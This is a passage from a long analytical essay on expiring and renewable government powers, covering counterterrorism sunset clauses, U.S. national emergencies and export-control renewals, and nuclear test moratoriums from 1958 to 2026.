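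Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 was to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing it, later once a year, and passed revised versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 then replaced it with a permanent law that kept many of its powers. By then the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland that prompted the original powers, but the government pointed to other dangers, including international terrorism.

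Between those revisions, Parliament renewed the act through orders that members could approve or reject but not amend. Sceptics had little room to bargain, because they had to either keep every power or remove them all at once. In the US Congress, by contrast, a renewal is an ordinary bill, so members can rewrite a power as a condition of keeping it.

Votes to renew expiring powers can become a formality. A 2011 act allows British ministers to restrict the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects whom no court has convicted. Those powers were to lapse after five years, and in 2016 the government asked Parliament to continue them for five more. The House of Commons approved the extension without a debate.

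Australia has an example much like the lone-wolf provision. In 2003 its parliament let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, detain people for questioning, and set the power to expire after three years. Parliament extended the power repeatedly, although ASIO never used it, and abolished it in 2020.

### Restraint or entrenchment

Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues for expiry dates. Repealing a permanent power over a president's veto takes two thirds of both chambers, but either chamber can end an expiring one by doing nothing. Congress can also attach new limits to a renewal, and a president who vetoes them loses the power. Officials who need a renewal have a reason to explain how they have used the power.

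Lauenroth draws a comparison with a law that had no expiry date. In September 2001 Congress authorized military force against those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had harboured them. Congress never managed to revise the law, and presidents have since cited it nearly forty times, for operations in countries as far apart as Niger and Yemen, and against the Islamic State, which most scholars thought the law did not cover.

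Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Fordham Law Review), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a crisis, an expiry date wins doubters' votes for a new power, but it seldom prompts the calmer review it is supposed to. Berman thinks supporters of expiry dates misjudge how the world will have changed by the time one arrives, and underestimate how far presidents dominate counterterrorism policy. Congress renews the power and so makes the mistake from the crisis lasting.

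It is hard to know whether expiry dates made the first vote easier. The Patriot Act passed by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, so it would very probably have passed without expiry dates, though perhaps with less support. Berman's account of what happens after that vote fits the evidence up to 2013 well. By then, Congress had made most of the temporary sections permanent, had kept renewing a power that nobody used, and had just renewed Section 702 with no real changes.

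The record since then supports the argument less. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, let the three Patriot Act powers lapse in 2020, and let Section 702 lapse in 2026. Because the legal authority for bulk collection had an expiry date, the program's defenders needed a new law and had to accept limits to get it. Otherwise, opponents would have had to pass a new law over the defenders' resistance.

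But the disclosure that made this possible came from a leak, not from the expiry dates. The phone program had run for seven years, through several renewals, before the public heard of it. The earlier warrantless program had also become public through the press, in 2005. A deadline gives legislators bargaining power, but only over what they know about. On this evidence, Lauenroth is right about reform but too hopeful that expiry dates will force disclosure.

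The argument about vetoes applies only when the president wants to keep the power. In 2020 Trump, who complained that officials had misused FISA against his campaign, was willing to let the powers lapse rather than sign the version Congress was considering.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, opposes most temporary laws on different grounds. Kysar argues that Congress enforces its own procedural rules and can sidestep them under pressure, so expiry dates do little to improve its decisions. In Kysar's view, they also disrupt planning, help the current majority lock in its preferences, and let legislators extract support from interest groups each time a deadline approaches. The argument is mainly about tax, and Kysar accepts that it is weaker in emergencies.

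Some of this fits surveillance law closely. In 2009, 2019 and 2023, Congress avoided a separate debate by putting extensions into bills it had to pass anyway, and it may do so again this month. The extensions of April 2026, first for ten days and then for six weeks, gave agencies and companies little basis for planning. There is less sign of legislators extracting favours from interest groups, perhaps because no industry depends on these powers as some depend on a tax break.

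Kysar's remedy would have a serious drawback here, though. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress has generally amended Section 702 only when renewing it. If the law had been permanent, Congress would probably have adopted the 2018 and 2024 limits later or not at all. It might not have adopted the 2024 expansions either, since the government also uses renewals to ask for more authority.

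### Who gets the blame

In all three countries, legislatures kept renewing powers that had done little or nothing, partly because legislators are more likely to be blamed for letting a power lapse than for renewing it needlessly. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack next year, and a surveillance power makes no difference to it. A legislator who lets the power lapse runs a 5 per cent risk that an attack will follow and opponents will point to the vote. A legislator who renews it avoids that blame. Needless renewal harms the people whose messages are searched, but most of them will never learn of the search. Even a legislator who thinks the power is useless is therefore safer voting to keep it.

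Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, gave NPR the official version of this view when Section 702 lapsed. He did not think the lapse was a terrible danger, but said "it is irresponsible to accept any risk in this area" when Congress could reduce it to zero. By that standard, Congress could never let a power expire as long as somebody thought it might help a little. The standard also ignores the power's harm to privacy.

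Lauenroth argues that an expiry date counters this timidity because it forces members to take a position. It can equally make them more timid, because doing nothing ends the program and members can expect to be blamed for that, whereas nobody is blamed for leaving a permanent law alone.

The certification provision weakened the expiry date as a restraint, but it also made the lapse of June 2026 politically safer to risk, because so little would stop. The Brennan Center told members that they need not believe warnings that surveillance would "go dark", because the certification would keep it running until the following March. Democrats could also blame the president's choice of Pulte. Members will not have the reassurance that surveillance will continue on 17 March 2027, when the collection itself is due to stop.

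## National emergencies and export controls renewed year after year

A president can renew a national emergency alone by signing a short notice, whereas Congress had to vote each time it renewed the draft or a surveillance power. Declaring an emergency lets the president use crisis powers that Congress has written into many different laws. Until the 1970s, declarations had no general expiry date. Now each one lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the oldest every year since 1980.

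### Truman's emergency

On 15 December 1950, as Chinese troops pushed American forces back in Korea, President Truman told the country that it was in great danger and blamed "the rulers of the Soviet Union" (*Radio and Television Report to the American People on the National Emergency*, 1950). The next day he proclaimed a national emergency, citing "the increasing menace of the forces of communist aggression" (State Department, *Editorial Note*).

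Truman named no event that would end the emergency. The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, but communist aggression was a much wider danger than the Korean War, and no law required anyone to decide whether that danger had passed. Congress could have ended the emergency by statute, as it did in 1921 with the shipping emergency President Wilson had declared in 1917, but it did not. Eisenhower and the four presidents after him left Truman's proclamation in force. The government also found new uses for it, as when the Treasury relied on it to freeze Cuban assets in 1963.

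In 1973 the Senate set up a special committee to study how to end Truman's emergency. The committee found three more still in force, according to Little's article for History.com. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one during the banking crisis of 1933, and Richard Nixon had declared one in 1970 over a postal strike and another in 1971 over the balance of payments.

The committee's compilation, *Emergency powers statutes* (1973), identified some 470 provisions that gave the executive branch extraordinary authority during a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) confirms the figure. Many of the provisions were mundane, letting agencies buy goods without advertising for bids, pay more than the usual limit to lease property, or exceed the normal number of military officers. Most were dormant until a president declared an emergency, but four emergencies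 were in force, so the government had standing access to powers that Congress had meant for rare occasions.

### The 1976 design

President Ford signed the National Emergencies Act on 14 September 1976. Under the act, powers that depended on existing emergencies ended two years later, though pending cases could continue. To use emergency powers after that, the president had to publish a declaration and specify which laws he was using. Each new emergency would lapse on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president sent Congress a renewal notice and published it.

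Congress also required each chamber to meet at least every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. It gave itself the power to end the emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature.

On paper this was a strong exit condition. An emergency would lapse by default on a set date, and Congress could overrule the president's judgement that the danger continued. But the president, who held the emergency powers, could also prevent them from lapsing, and an emergency would not end if Congress failed to hold its reviews.

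The National Emergencies Act ended the old emergency powers, except those under the Trading With the Enemy Act, the 1917 law behind the Cuban asset freeze. Truman's emergency stopped supplying new authority in September 1978, 25 years after the Korean armistice. In 1977 Congress restricted the 1917 law to wartime but let presidents continue existing uses if they found each year that this was in the national interest. Trump signed the latest finding on Cuba on 20 August 2026, extending the authority to 14 September 2027 (Colon, 2026, *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year*). Part of the embargo's legal basis therefore still goes back to an emergency declared during the Korean War.

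### Renewal by notice

The oldest emergency now in force is the one President Carter declared on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981. Trump renewed the emergency on 3 November 2026, almost 47 years after it began. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), he gave his reasons in one sentence, saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries were still carrying out their agreements of January 1981.

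Few people would dispute the first reason after this year's war with Iran, but the emergency also continued through calmer periods, including the year Iran and the United States concluded a nuclear agreement. "Normal relations" is a much more demanding condition for ending it than the release of the hostages, and the president decides whether that condition has been met.

Congress received the Iran notice along with three others, on weapons proliferation, Nicaragua and investments in Chinese military companies. It did not have to vote for the emergencies to continue. That day the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026).

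About 50 national emergencies were in force in late June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Most support economic sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze foreign property and block transactions, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. If the emergency ends, the sanctions based on it generally end too. A president who wants to keep sanctions on a hostile government therefore has to call the situation an emergency every year, however familiar it has become, so many renewals are in effect decisions to continue a foreign policy.

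Presidents end emergencies when they no longer want the measures attached to them. George H. W. Bush ended the Nicaraguan emergency in March 1990, weeks after the Sandinista government lost an election, and the South African one in July 1991, as South Africa was dismantling apartheid. Barack Obama ended the Liberian emergency in 2015. All three decisions followed a large change in the country concerned.

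An emergency can outlast the measures it was declared to support. In 2014 Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraqi assets but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose global tariffs. A month later he renewed the emergency he had used to justify them.

A few emergencies seem to have lapsed because no president renewed them, which is how the 1976 act was meant to work. One, declared in May 2020, concerned foreign threats to the electricity grid. Trump declared a new emergency on the same subject in August 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). Another protected Russian assets linked to uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons. By the time it expired in 2013, a new emergency already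 covered the same property. A lapse ends the existing authority, but a president can still declare another emergency.

### Six-month reviews and the veto

For decades, Congress neglected the six-month reviews required by the National Emergencies Act. It should have reviewed the Iran emergency alone more than 90 times. When the act had been in force for over 40 years, the Brennan Center noted that Congress had never voted to end an emergency. By then, the center had counted 136 powers that a declaration could make available, including powers to take over radio stations and to suspend a ban on testing chemical weapons on unwitting people.

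The neglect arose partly because Congress had lost its strongest check. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber of Congress overturn a decision to allow an immigrant to stay. The Court held that congressional actions with this kind of legal effect must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Concurrent resolutions do not go to the president, so Congress could no longer use one to end an emergency. In 1985, Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

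The change shifted power from Congress to the president. If every member votes, ending an emergency took 218 representatives and 51 senators under the 1976 rules. Ending one over a veto now takes 290 and 67, a majority that Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls "effectively insurmountable". A president can therefore preserve an emergency with the support of 34 senators.

In February 2019, Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Both chambers of Congress voted twice that year to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions, as POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* recounts. Under the original act, the first vote would have ended the emergency. Congress has succeeded in ending an emergency once, with a resolution that ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. President Biden signed it, but he had already planned to end the emergency that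 May.

The act still lets opponents force members of Congress to take a position. Its fast-track procedures are meant to let a simple majority reach a final vote in each chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The Senate used them to vote on Trump's energy emergency, which survived by 51 votes to 47, according to PolicySoup's *S.J. Res. 71 (119th)*.

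House leaders found a way around the deadlines. In February 2025 Trump declared an emergency over drugs crossing the Canadian border and used it to justify tariffs. The next month the House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for a resolution to end the emergency, which suspended the countdown to a required vote. Kysar identified this weakness in expiry dates, since Congress polices its own procedures. BillTrack50's *HJRes72* shows that the House did pass a resolution against the Canadian emergency in February 2026, 11 months after a member introduced it. The emergency was still in force in June.

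### Export controls without a statute

The United States began controlling peacetime exports to the Soviet bloc in the late 1940s. Companies needed a licence to sell many goods with both civilian and military uses. By the 1980s the controls rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which had an expiry date. Congress was supposed to revisit the rules regularly and balance security against the interests of exporters.

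Whenever the Export Administration Act lapsed, the president declared its expiry a national emergency and kept the export rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Brennan Center's list of national emergencies shows that these stopgaps grew longer.

| Emergency declared | Emergency ended | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | December 1983 | 2 months |
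| March 1984 | July 1985 | 15 months |
| September 1990 | September 1993 | 3 years |
| June 1994, replaced that August | April 2001 | 7 years |
| August 2001 | Still in force | 25 years |

The Soviet Union, the original target of the controls, dissolved during the third of these periods, but the controls continued, with more emphasis on terrorism, the spread of weapons and, later, China. Officials could point to other buyers who might misuse the same goods. There was a real case for keeping many of the rules, and the emergencies prevented the kind of accidental lapse Madison had feared.

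Emergency declarations also removed the pressure to agree on a new law. The president lost little when the act lapsed, so the deadline gave Congress far less bargaining power than the deadlines in surveillance law did. In November 1990, six weeks after the act expired, Bush refused to sign a renewal because it would have required sanctions over chemical weapons. He could reject Congress's terms because his emergency declaration already kept the controls in force. Congress could also postpone difficult choices without leaving companies free to export whatever they liked.

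The last full lapse began in August 2001, and Congress took 17 years to pass a replacement with no expiry date, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. By then, many members wanted tighter limits on China's access to American technology.

Even that did not end the emergency. Congress kept three sections of the old act, which impose sanctions over missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and breaches of export controls agreed with allies. It told the president to carry them out under the 1977 law, which requires an emergency. Trump gave this as the reason for extending the emergency another year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025). The notice still describes an "unusual and extraordinary threat" related to the expiry of the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress has since repealed. A record of the U.S.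 House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026) shows that the emergency was renewed again this August.

### Making each renewal harder

Several reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress approves them. A bill from the current session of Congress would end a declaration after 20 days on which the chambers meet, unless Congress passed a resolution approving it. Representative Chip Roy's *Article One Act* (2026) would also require Congress to enact a resolution for each later renewal. In November, the law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

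Such rules would put the burden back on supporters. But if Congress had to approve all 50 or so emergencies each year, it would average about one renewal vote a week. Members might approve renewals in batches, much as the British Parliament routinely renewed counterterrorism powers.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article on responding to terrorist attacks. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent and the two after that 70 per cent. Every later extension, starting about half a year into the emergency, would need 80 per cent.

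Under the final threshold, 88 representatives could block a renewal in a House with all 435 members voting. Today, even 289 cannot end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

South Africa's constitution contains a milder version. The apartheid government declared a nationwide state of emergency in 1986 and renewed it every year until 1990. Under section 37 of the 1996 constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. A majority of all members can approve the first extension. Each later one needs 60 per cent, and the threshold rises no further. The Assembly must debate each extension in public, and courts can rule on whether the declaration or any extension is valid.

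The main objection to requiring a larger majority for each renewal is that the danger may not shrink between renewals. A minority could end powers that the country still needs, or demand unrelated concessions for its votes. In August 1941, the House extended draftees' service by a single vote. A 60 per cent rule would have defeated the extension shortly before Pearl Harbor.

Defenders can reply that only the extraordinary powers would end. If a threat proves lasting, a simple majority can pass an ordinary law to address it, after a proper debate and subject to the usual constitutional limits. Congress eventually did this with export controls, and the 1941 extension was an ordinary law too. A minority would also hesitate to block powers that the public thought necessary, since voters tend to punish a lapse more than a needless renewal.

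This reply is persuasive for powers such as detention without charge, which were Ackerman's main concern. It is less persuasive for sanctions or export controls, where even a short gap could let assets or technology leave for good. It also leaves a bare majority able to make a disputed power permanent by putting it in ordinary law.

Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would also be a better test of agreement than of danger. The House's nearly unanimous vote to renew the draft in 1967 would have met even an 80 per cent threshold. Its votes to renew Section 702 had 65 per cent support in 2024 and 55 per cent in April 2026. Ackerman did not design his rule for either program, but these votes suggest it would mainly end powers on which the parties or their members were already divided.

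Governments may also try to avoid the rule. When COVID-19 reached South Africa in March 2020, the government used its Disaster Management Act instead of section 37. Under that act, a minister could extend the state of disaster by a month at a time without a vote in the Assembly, and it lasted until April 2022. An American president facing a 60 per cent vote could try letting the old emergency expire and declaring a new one. A rising-majority rule would therefore also have to limit new declarations over the same threat.

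## Nuclear test moratoriums, 1958 to today

A president can end a national emergency alone, but a government that stops testing nuclear weapons has to consider whether its rivals will stop too. Countries have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each justified their tests by pointing to the other's, but they also tried several times to stop through reciprocal restraint.

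### Parallel pledges, 1958–1961

Radioactive fallout from the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s caused protests around the world (Congressional Research Service, 2002). In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. Both carried on with tests they had already planned. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva agreed on the outline of a monitoring system. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

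Negotiations opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union broke the condition by testing on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that the United States no longer had any obligation under its offer but would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped as well. If Eisenhower had applied his own condition strictly, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

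Eisenhower later extended the American pledge to the end of 1959. That August, the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. As the American pledge neared its end, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York called for underground tests, arguing that the country could not risk falling behind (Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*). The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, would accept only a "week-to-week" extension while the Geneva talks continued, according to Papers Past's *U.S. A-Test Ban*.

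Much of the dispute was about verification. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, which records a secret discussion in late 1959, notes that the Geneva scientists had based their view of underground monitoring largely on a single explosion. American tests in October 1958 then suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Soviet experts rejected the new data.

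In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) blamed the Soviet experts for the lack of progress and let the US pledge to stop testing lapse on 31 December. He said the United States was now "free to resume" but would announce any tests in advance. The country did not test for another 20 months, and neither superpower wanted to be the first to resume.

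France had not promised to stop testing and was not at the Geneva talks. It tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet pledge depended on the restraint of "the Western powers", so Moscow could argue that an American ally had already broken the condition. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. It began two days later and set off more than 50 explosions by early November, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons.

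The French tests were probably more of an excuse than a cause. The Soviet Union had waited 18 months after the first one, and a series on that scale takes months to prepare, so preparations must have begun while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but needed nearly eight months to resume tests in the atmosphere. In March 1962 President Kennedy rejected another informal moratorium, saying a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place.

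### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, President Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added that a declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

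The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was much easier to agree on than the 1958 moratorium. The United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's atmospheric tests from a distance, and the treaty exempted underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. It also required them to give up less, since both had finished large atmospheric test series in late 1962 and could continue developing weapons underground. The United States carried out well over half of its 1,054 tests after signing the treaty.

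The treaty was harder to end than Kennedy's pledge, which would have lapsed as soon as any state tested in the atmosphere. China did so in October 1964, and France continued atmospheric testing until 1974. Another country's test does not automatically free a treaty member. To leave, a member must give three months' notice and state that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States and the Soviet Union remained in the treaty despite the Chinese and French tests.

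The American psychologist Charles Osgood had recently proposed a way for rivals to begin disarming without negotiating first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. One government announces a small concession that its rival can check, and invites a matching step. It carries out the concession on the promised date whatever the rival does, and takes more small steps even if the rival is slow to respond. If the rival reciprocates, the concessions can grow. Throughout, the government keeps enough weapons to deter an attack, and it responds firmly if the rival tries to take advantage.

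Osgood's scheme is meant to overcome the mistrust that can keep both sides from cooperating in an assurance game. A concession that gives up something of value is more convincing than a promise, and a series of concessions is hard to dismiss as a trick. Unlike a conditional commitment, the scheme begins with steps that do not depend on what the rival does.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the events of 1963 broadly supported this idea. After Kennedy's speech, the Soviet press printed the full text and the government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within days the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, and after the test ban Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union. In Etzioni's account, small gestures made larger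 agreements possible.

But the timing makes it hard to credit the speech with the treaty. Khrushchev had already agreed to receive American and British negotiators in Moscow, and Kennedy announced those talks in the same speech. The Cuban Missile Crisis eight months earlier had frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Some of the Soviet gestures also gave up little, since missiles were replacing bombers anyway. Kennedy's test pledge did not fully follow Osgood's scheme either, because it was conditional from the start. The case is consistent with the claim that small, visible steps help governments that already want to stop, but it is weak evidence that such steps can make governments want to stop.

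### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–1987

A later Soviet moratorium was a better test of Osgood's scheme. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and extended the halt repeatedly, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests before the halt ended. In December 1986 his government warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test took place on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February.

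The Reagan administration gave two reasons for refusing. It doubted that the United States could verify Soviet compliance with existing limits (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The Senate still had not approved a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, amid arguments over Soviet cheating (Arms Control Wonk, *The return of nuclear testing?*). The administration also said that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, to check old designs and develop new ones.

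Better monitoring could have met the first objection but not the second, because a government that wanted its own tests more than an end to its rival's was not in an assurance game. Gorbachev did win over some of the American public and Congress. In 1986 he let American scientists set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site, and the House voted 234 to 155 for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests. House leaders dropped the measure that October, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik.

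Congress had more success with anti-satellite weapons. In August 1983, the Soviet Union announced that it would not test such weapons in space as long as other countries also refrained. In September 1985, the United States destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile fired from a fighter jet. That December, Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted such a test with a dedicated anti-satellite weapon after 3 October 1985. Congress had specified the rival, the kind of test and the starting date, which left little room for dispute about whether the condition had been met. The limit held partly because Congress renewed it through spending bills, which a president could not easily veto. The Soviet Union did not test, and the Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988.

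### The 1992 amendment, clause by clause

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990 and had dissolved by 1992. France suspended testing in April 1992. Many members of Congress wanted the United States to stop for a year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The Bush administration objected in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (The American Presidency Project) that testing was essential to a credible deterrent and that a halt would delay safety improvements.

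Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell proposed a longer plan, which the Senate adopted by 68 votes to 26 on 3 August (LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*). It became section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (1992), a spending act for energy and water projects that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush signed the act on 2 October, a month before the presidential election, although he objected to the testing limits.

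The opening clause banned all tests until 1 July 1993, a nine-month halt that did not depend on what any other country did. This gave the next president time to decide on a policy.

The next clauses gave the weapons laboratories a last chance to fix known problems by allowing up to 15 tests between July 1993 and the end of September 1996. Each test had to address the safety or reliability of existing weapons, and British tests at the Nevada site counted toward the total. Before any testing, the president had to send Congress a report that explained which tests were necessary and set out a plan for a worldwide ban by 30 September 1996, which gave diplomats a deadline.

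The final clause barred the United States from conducting underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the prohibition would be "lifted". A foreign test would allow the president to resume testing but would not require him to.

According to LCV, an American environmental group, the amendment the Senate passed made an exception only for a test by the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that succeeded the Soviet Union. The final law refers to any foreign state, so even a test by a country with no bearing on the American arsenal would lift the ban. The clause does not provide for restoring the ban if the foreign state stops testing again, or specify who decides whether a test has taken place.

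President Clinton never used the 15 tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt, provided that no other country tested. China tested that October. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible American test but did not resume testing, either then or when France carried out six tests in 1995 and early 1996.

In June 1996, some senators worried that a serious fault might appear in an American weapon after the ban took effect on 30 September but before the planned test ban treaty came into force. The law would then prevent a test to fix it. One reply, recorded in the debate on GovInfo, was that preparing such a test would take a year or more anyway. Clinton had also promised to consider leaving the treaty if his officials could no longer vouch for a vital weapon, which would have let the United States resume testing because of the condition of its own weapons rather than a rival's behaviour.

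### Why the United States did not resume

India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which lifted the American ban less than two years after it began. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* still contains the clause with its 1996 date, but the clause has not barred testing for 28 years. The United States last tested in September 1992.

One reason is that the weapons laboratories found other ways to do most of what explosive tests had done. Since 1993 they have checked the arsenal with computer simulations, laboratory experiments and subcritical tests, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The government carried out 34 subcritical tests between the start of the moratorium and August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Rusten (2026), in *Preserving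 the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that the energy and defense secretaries have formally confirmed each year since 1996 that the arsenal does not require explosive tests. Simulation let the government stop explosive testing and still check its weapons, much as higher pay let it end the draft and still staff the army.

Countries negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as the deadline set in 1992 approached, and it opened for signature in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Clinton signed it, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. But 188 states have signed, and a signatory is not supposed to act against the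 treaty's purpose. A test would therefore do the United States more diplomatic harm than it would have in 1992.

Resuming tests would also be slow and expensive. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision. In 2002 the Energy Department's inspector general found that even a three-year restart was "at risk", and test readiness has had no separate funding since the 2010 budget year. Avoiding tests has not saved much money. For 2026, the nuclear weapons agency requested $4.2 billion for the research program that includes much of the work that replaces testing, and restarting tests would add to that expense.

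American officials also had a competitive reason not to test. China is known to have tested only 45 times, so it could learn more from renewed testing than the United States could. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. An Indian or North Korean test satisfied the wording of the 1992 law but did not change this reasoning, because an American test in reply would not have undone what India or North Korea had learned.

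The United States did not resume nuclear testing because successive presidents preferred, on balance, not to. The provision allowing it to do so if another country tested had little effect. Only open testing by Russia or China would have mattered, and both said they would refrain as long as the United States did.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, which were tests of delivery systems and involved no nuclear explosions. Within days, the energy secretary said the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions either. President Putin told his military to draw up options for resuming nuclear tests, and his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did.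 China said it would keep to its own moratorium.

American officials later gave a different explanation. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese explosions. He accused China of conducting one on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, said "equal basis" meant responding to the standard set by China or Russia, not returning to huge atmospheric tests. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported that the United States was ready to match the alleged low-yield explosions, but Yeaw gave no date.

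Nobody outside the US government has confirmed the accusation that China conducted a nuclear test. The test ban treaty's monitoring network recorded two seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the date of the alleged test (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, and the head of the treaty organization said the data were insufficient to determine their cause. Norwegian seismologists found a signal that was consistent with an explosion but could also have come from an earthquake.

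China allegedly hid the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences estimated that this could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. At known test sites, comparison with records of past explosions may reveal new explosions of a few tons or less, but it is harder to distinguish them from other events. The treaty would allow inspectors to check the site, but only after it enters into force.

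The same report found that even explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons could help improve some weapon designs. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) argues for resuming tests and cites American suspicions about Chinese testing dating to the 1990s. If the suspicions are right, the United States has observed a stricter moratorium than its rivals. But responding to a few concealed tests with open ones would free Russia and China to test openly and at much larger yields.

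Hamilton's question of who shall judge the danger applies here too. The Soviet test series of 1961 took place in the atmosphere, where nobody could miss it. In 2026 one side says it has detected a breach, but it has not published most of its evidence, and it would itself decide whether to respond.

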